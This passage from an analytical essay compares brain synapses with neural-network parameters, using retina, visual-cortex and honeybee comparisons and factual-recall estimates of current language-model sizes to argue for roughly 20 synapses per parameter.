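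A commenter on Byrnes's post gave a closer example. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but it must use all its parameters to compute the colour of a single point. A large, mostly empty table takes much more memory, but looking up a point in it is almost instant. On this view, the brain is like the table because it has a great many synapses but few are active at any moment, and a language model is like the compact network.

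Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to save any computation by being so big. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a thought that uses a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. Byrnes put one step of GPT-3, including the backward pass that training uses to correct the weights, at 3 × 10¹¹, a tenth as much. But at two FLOP per parameter, the forward pass alone takes about that many. A backward pass usually takes twice as many FLOP as a forward pass, which would cut GPT-3's advantage to about threefold during training.

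The comparison is shaky because nobody knows whether one step of GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought. Cannell also rejects the idea that a language model knows 100 times more than a person, since people are more capable. Byrnes thinks people's advantage is in working out things they don't yet know, which depends less on stored information. Their exchange didn't settle how large a penalty compression carries, and Byrnes became a little less confident as a result.

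The commenter estimates that the language areas of the cortex use about 10²² FLOP for learning over a lifetime, and that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³. If these figures are roughly right, the brain learned language with 30 times less computation and several orders of magnitude less data than GPT-3, which may be a benefit of the brain's size.

### Which figure matters for which forecast

Stored information is the relevant figure for *running* a finished model. A model that only has to store what a person knows needs 10⁹ to 10¹² bits. This is a minimum, because nobody has shown how to compress a capable model that far, and Cannell may be right about the cost. It also applies only if the model has stopped learning. Byrnes expects powerful AI to keep updating its weights while it works, so it would still need some of the scratchpad.

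A memory test can't determine how large a model must be during *training*, because P in Cotra's formula is the number of parameters during training, including spare ones. How many spare parameters a model needs depends on how much data it gets, and the brain is a poor guide because it gets far less data. Cotra's short-horizon estimate gives a network of 300 trillion parameters 3 × 10¹³ stretches of data, each 32 seconds long, for a total of about 10¹⁵ seconds, or a million human lifetimes. Hinton sums up the brain's position in his slides as "Synapses are much cheaper than training cases". Developers with a large supply of data are often in the opposite position and can train a smaller model for longer. How much smaller is unknown, and where data is scarce, as in jobs with long horizons, they may have to use many parameters for little data, as the brain does.

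Adjusting for stored information therefore reduces the implied parameter count for a running model by a factor of 360 to 360,000, from 100 trillion to between 280 million and 280 billion. For a model in training, stored information gives no reason to change the count, so the factor is 1 and the count stays at 100 trillion.

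## Comparing networks and brain tissue that do similar work

Memory tests give only a minimum size for a finished model. A more direct test is to find a job that a network and a piece of nervous tissue both do about equally well, and divide one size by the other:

synapses per parameter = synapses in the tissue / parameters in the network

The hard part is finding a job that is really the same for both.

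### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known comparison of this kind, though he counted computer instructions instead of parameters. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand its job fairly well. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he notes that a million fibres leave each retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene, and that the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

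10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec's estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He also allowed one byte of memory for each of 100 trillion synapses, but that assumes something like the simple rule of one parameter per synapse, so it doesn't test the rule.

Moravec's programs are a poor guide to parameter counts because people wrote them by hand. As in the simple eye, one small set of perhaps 25 weights can detect edges across a whole image. Dividing the retina's synapses by 25 would make each parameter equivalent to tens of millions of synapses. *Parameter vs Synapse?* objects that when programmers understand a task this well, their code is probably much more efficient than a learned network. Moravec knew that his figure depended on efficient code, and in *ripples and puddles* he acknowledges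 that representing each neuron separately would take more computation, "maybe a lot".

Carlsmith gives enough detail to roughly answer the forum post's question of how many parameters a learned model would need to match a retina. In 2017, Batty and colleagues trained a small network to predict the spikes of primate ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres leave the retina. It captured about 80% of the explainable variation in those spikes. Its layer sizes imply about 55,000 weights. Estimates of the number of synapses in the retina range from 1 billion to 10 billion, or 1,000 to 10,000 for each of the million ganglion cells.

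If every ganglion cell needed its own network, each synapse would equal 5 to 55 parameters. But human ganglion cells come in only about 20 types. If all the cells of one type shared a network, 1.1 million parameters would be enough for the whole retina, and each parameter would replace roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. Weight sharing alone changes the estimate from more than one parameter per synapse to far less than one.

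Neither figure is reliable, since the network processed only small black-and-white images and didn't have to adapt to changes in brightness. Running a million copies of the network would also take about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 100,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. The retina learns much less than the cortex, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

### An image classifier and the visual cortex

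The visual cortex is a better test because it learns to recognise things. Carlsmith uses it in his functional method, which starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scales up to the whole brain. The machine he uses for comparison is EfficientNet-B2, a network that chooses among 1,000 labels for a photograph. The right label is among its top five guesses 95% of the time, compared with 94.9% for one person who took a similar test.

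EfficientNet-B2 has about 9.2 million parameters. The visual areas have roughly 28 trillion synapses, a fifth of the neocortex's total. Simple division gives

2.8 × 10¹³ / 9.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 million synapses per parameter.

This comparison is unfair to the brain, because the visual cortex also follows movement, judges depth and fills in things it can't see. Carlsmith cites recordings from 307 neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1). The picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. People also recognise many more than 1,000 kinds of object, and they cope with unusual views better than classifiers do. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to be less predictable, classifiers did 40 to 45% worse than on their usual tests.

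A fairer calculation requires knowing what share of the visual cortex does this job and how large a network must be to do it as well as a person. Carlsmith guesses at both, but in terms of computation, so the table uses similar guesses for parameters. BiT-L is a later classifier that handles ObjectNet better, and the last row is based on the assumption that a network would have to be ten times larger still to fully match human performance.

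| Tissue doing the job | Synapses | Network | Parameters | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of visual cortex | 2.8 trillion | EfficientNet-B2 | 9.2 million | 300,000 |
| 1% of visual cortex | 280 billion | BiT-L | 930 million | 300 |
| 1% of V1 | 21 billion | Ten times BiT-L | 9.3 billion | 2 |

(V1 has about 300 million neurons by the estimate Carlsmith uses, and the table gives each of them 7,000 synapses. He thinks the true number of neurons could be ten times higher, which would raise the last ratio to about 20.)

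The results span five orders of magnitude, mostly because of guesswork. Carlsmith compares asking what share of the tissue's work a network does to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Some evidence does count against very small shares. Networks trained only to label pictures can predict about half of the explainable activity in several visual areas of monkeys. By Carlsmith's rough calculation, that is at least 7% of the activity in V1, so the 1% in the last row is probably too low.

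Much of the ratio of 300 in the middle row comes from weight sharing. BiT-L does about 10¹¹ FLOP per image, or roughly 50 multiplications and 50 additions for each parameter. If it had separate weights for every position, it would have about 50 billion parameters, and the ratio would fall to 6. Harder visual tasks can also raise computation much more than parameters. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in one picture, takes about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 but has only 52 million parameters.

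Eric Drexler made similar comparisons for speech and translation in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. According to Carlsmith's summary, he assigned at least 0.1% of the brain to recognising speech and 1% to translating, and compared them with two systems from the mid-2010s. Those shares contain 100 billion and 1 trillion synapses, and each system had on the order of 100 million parameters, so one parameter corresponds to about 1,000 synapses for speech and 10,000 for translation. The shares are again guesses, and a human translator understands much more of a text than those systems did.

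### What bees can show

Comparing a network with a small animal's brain involves less guesswork. A honeybee has about a million neurons and, by a rough estimate, a billion synapses. In 2004, Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues trained bees to fly through a maze, look at a sample picture and then choose the identical picture from four, with sugar water as the reward. In later tests, the correct picture matched the sample only in category, so a bee might see one landscape and have to choose a different one. The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

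A network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019 does something similar. Given one labelled picture of each of five kinds of object, it sorts new pictures with 73% accuracy, using about 12 million parameters. The bee's mushroom bodies, which do much of its learning, make up about a third of its brain. If synapses are spread evenly through the brain, the mushroom bodies have about 300 million. That is about 25 synapses per parameter, or 80 counting the whole brain.

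The two tests aren't equally hard. The maze was so large that the bees probably saw the pictures at only about 20 by 20 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for the network. The network had also been trained for exactly this task on tens of thousands of labelled pictures, whereas the bees had practised only matching identical ones. A bee also uses the same brain to fly, smell and find its way home. A specialised network should need fewer parameters than one that does all this, so the comparison can't show that 12 million parameters would replace a bee's brain.

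The comparison is better evidence against each synapse being equivalent to a very large number of parameters. If each were equivalent to 1,000, as the first attempt to imitate a single neuron seemed to suggest, the mushroom bodies would be equivalent to 300 billion parameters, yet a network 25,000 times smaller does at least this part of their work.

### The size of current language models

Language models do a much wider range of work, so comparing them with a whole brain is more reasonable. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model Li tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has 1 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters in such a model is a better predictor of how many facts it stores than the number in use at once. The total is therefore the fairer figure to compare with synapses,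 most of which are also inactive at any given moment.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their main models, so Li estimates them from factual recall. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15.9 percentage points to the score on a set of increasingly obscure questions. Running this relationship backwards turns a score into a size. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4%, so the second should be larger by a factor of

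10^(2.9 / 15.9) ≈ 1.5.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 trillion | 1.7–17.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |

The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges, because the estimates above a trillion parameters are calibrated on only two open models. The estimates are also too low for models that often decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters and the earlier Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion. Li attributes the lower estimate to more refusals, not to a smaller model.

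The method also can't give an answer as high as 100 trillion. A perfect score would correspond to

5.3 trillion × 10^(16.6 / 15.9) ≈ 59 trillion.

Unsurprisingly, then, every estimate falls below the number of synapses in the brain. But a score of 83% is well short of perfect, and a model of about the brain's size should have scored much higher if the relationship holds.

By late 2026, the strongest models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Li's tests stop in June 2026, and some of these models are newer and may be larger. But a model with 100 trillion parameters would be 19 times the estimated size of GPT-5.5 Pro. All the known and estimated sizes are also far below Cotra's central figure of 300 trillion.

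### Does one parameter do the work of many synapses?

GPT-5.5 Pro has 5.3 trillion parameters, about one for every 19 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. This doesn't mean that one parameter can do the work of 19 synapses, because the model and the brain differ in their abilities, their training and how they use their weights.

A language model has no body to control and normally stops changing its weights after release, so it may be fairer to compare it with only part of the brain. The tenth of the cortex that Byrnes assigned to language and general knowledge has about 14 trillion synapses, or fewer than three per GPT-5.5 Pro parameter. That share is probably too small for a model that also does mathematics and plans long pieces of work, so the fair ratio for these abilities may be between 3 and 19 synapses per parameter.

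Models also learn from far more text. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would get through about 10 billion words, while developers train large models on more than 10 trillion. Extra text can make up for missing parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to language models with N parameters trained on D tokens:

prediction error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

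By this formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens does about as well as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. But with only 10 billion tokens, the last term is so large that no number of parameters could match either model. People learn language from about that much text or less, along with everything they see and hear, so the formula can't describe how the brain learns or be used to convert its synapses into parameters.

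Another difference is how often each weight is used. A language model uses its weights to produce each token, so at 50 tokens a second, a weight in constant use is applied 50 times a second. An average synapse receives 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. The higher rate lets a model do much more computation with each weight. Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which adds more computation.

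This extra computation can make up for having fewer parameters on reasoning tasks, but it helps much less with factual knowledge. Li found that letting a model think before answering raised its factual score by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. The "Pro" version of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI designed for harder reasoning, scored 0.9 points above the standard version.

Better training has a similarly uneven effect. Li cites a finding that ability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months, and gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion one from 2023. Those two figures don't agree, because doubling at that rate for three years would give more than a thousandfold gain. But even a tenfold gain in three years means that, for reasoning, the number of synapses a parameter is worth depends on when the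 model was trained.

### The case that models are still too small

Someone who thinks brain-like size matters can accept all of this and still argue that today's models are too small. Developers choose sizes they can afford to train and run, so existing models show what size was enough for certain jobs, but not how much better a model with 100 trillion parameters would be.

Li's results give this view some support, since knowledge of rare facts keeps rising with model size and the best models still answer only 22 to 28% of the most obscure questions. The earlier argument that spare synapses help when examples are scarce also gives it some support, since the brain learns from at most a thousandth as much text as language models do.

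The argument about scarce examples seems stronger than the one about facts. Some of Li's hardest questions are about the work of computer scientists whose papers have between 10 and 50 citations. Few people could answer these questions either, and a model can miss all of them and still match a person at almost any job. But no comparison so far has tested whether a network of a few trillion parameters can learn from as little experience as a person, which is the ability that brain-like size is most likely to improve.

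For work that models already do well, mostly with text and code, these comparisons imply one parameter for every 6 to 60 synapses, with 20 a reasonable guess. For a brain with 100 trillion synapses, that gives 1.7 to 17 trillion parameters, with 5 trillion as the central estimate. For the full range of human abilities, including learning from little data, the ratio could be as low as one synapse per parameter, which would give 100 trillion parameters.
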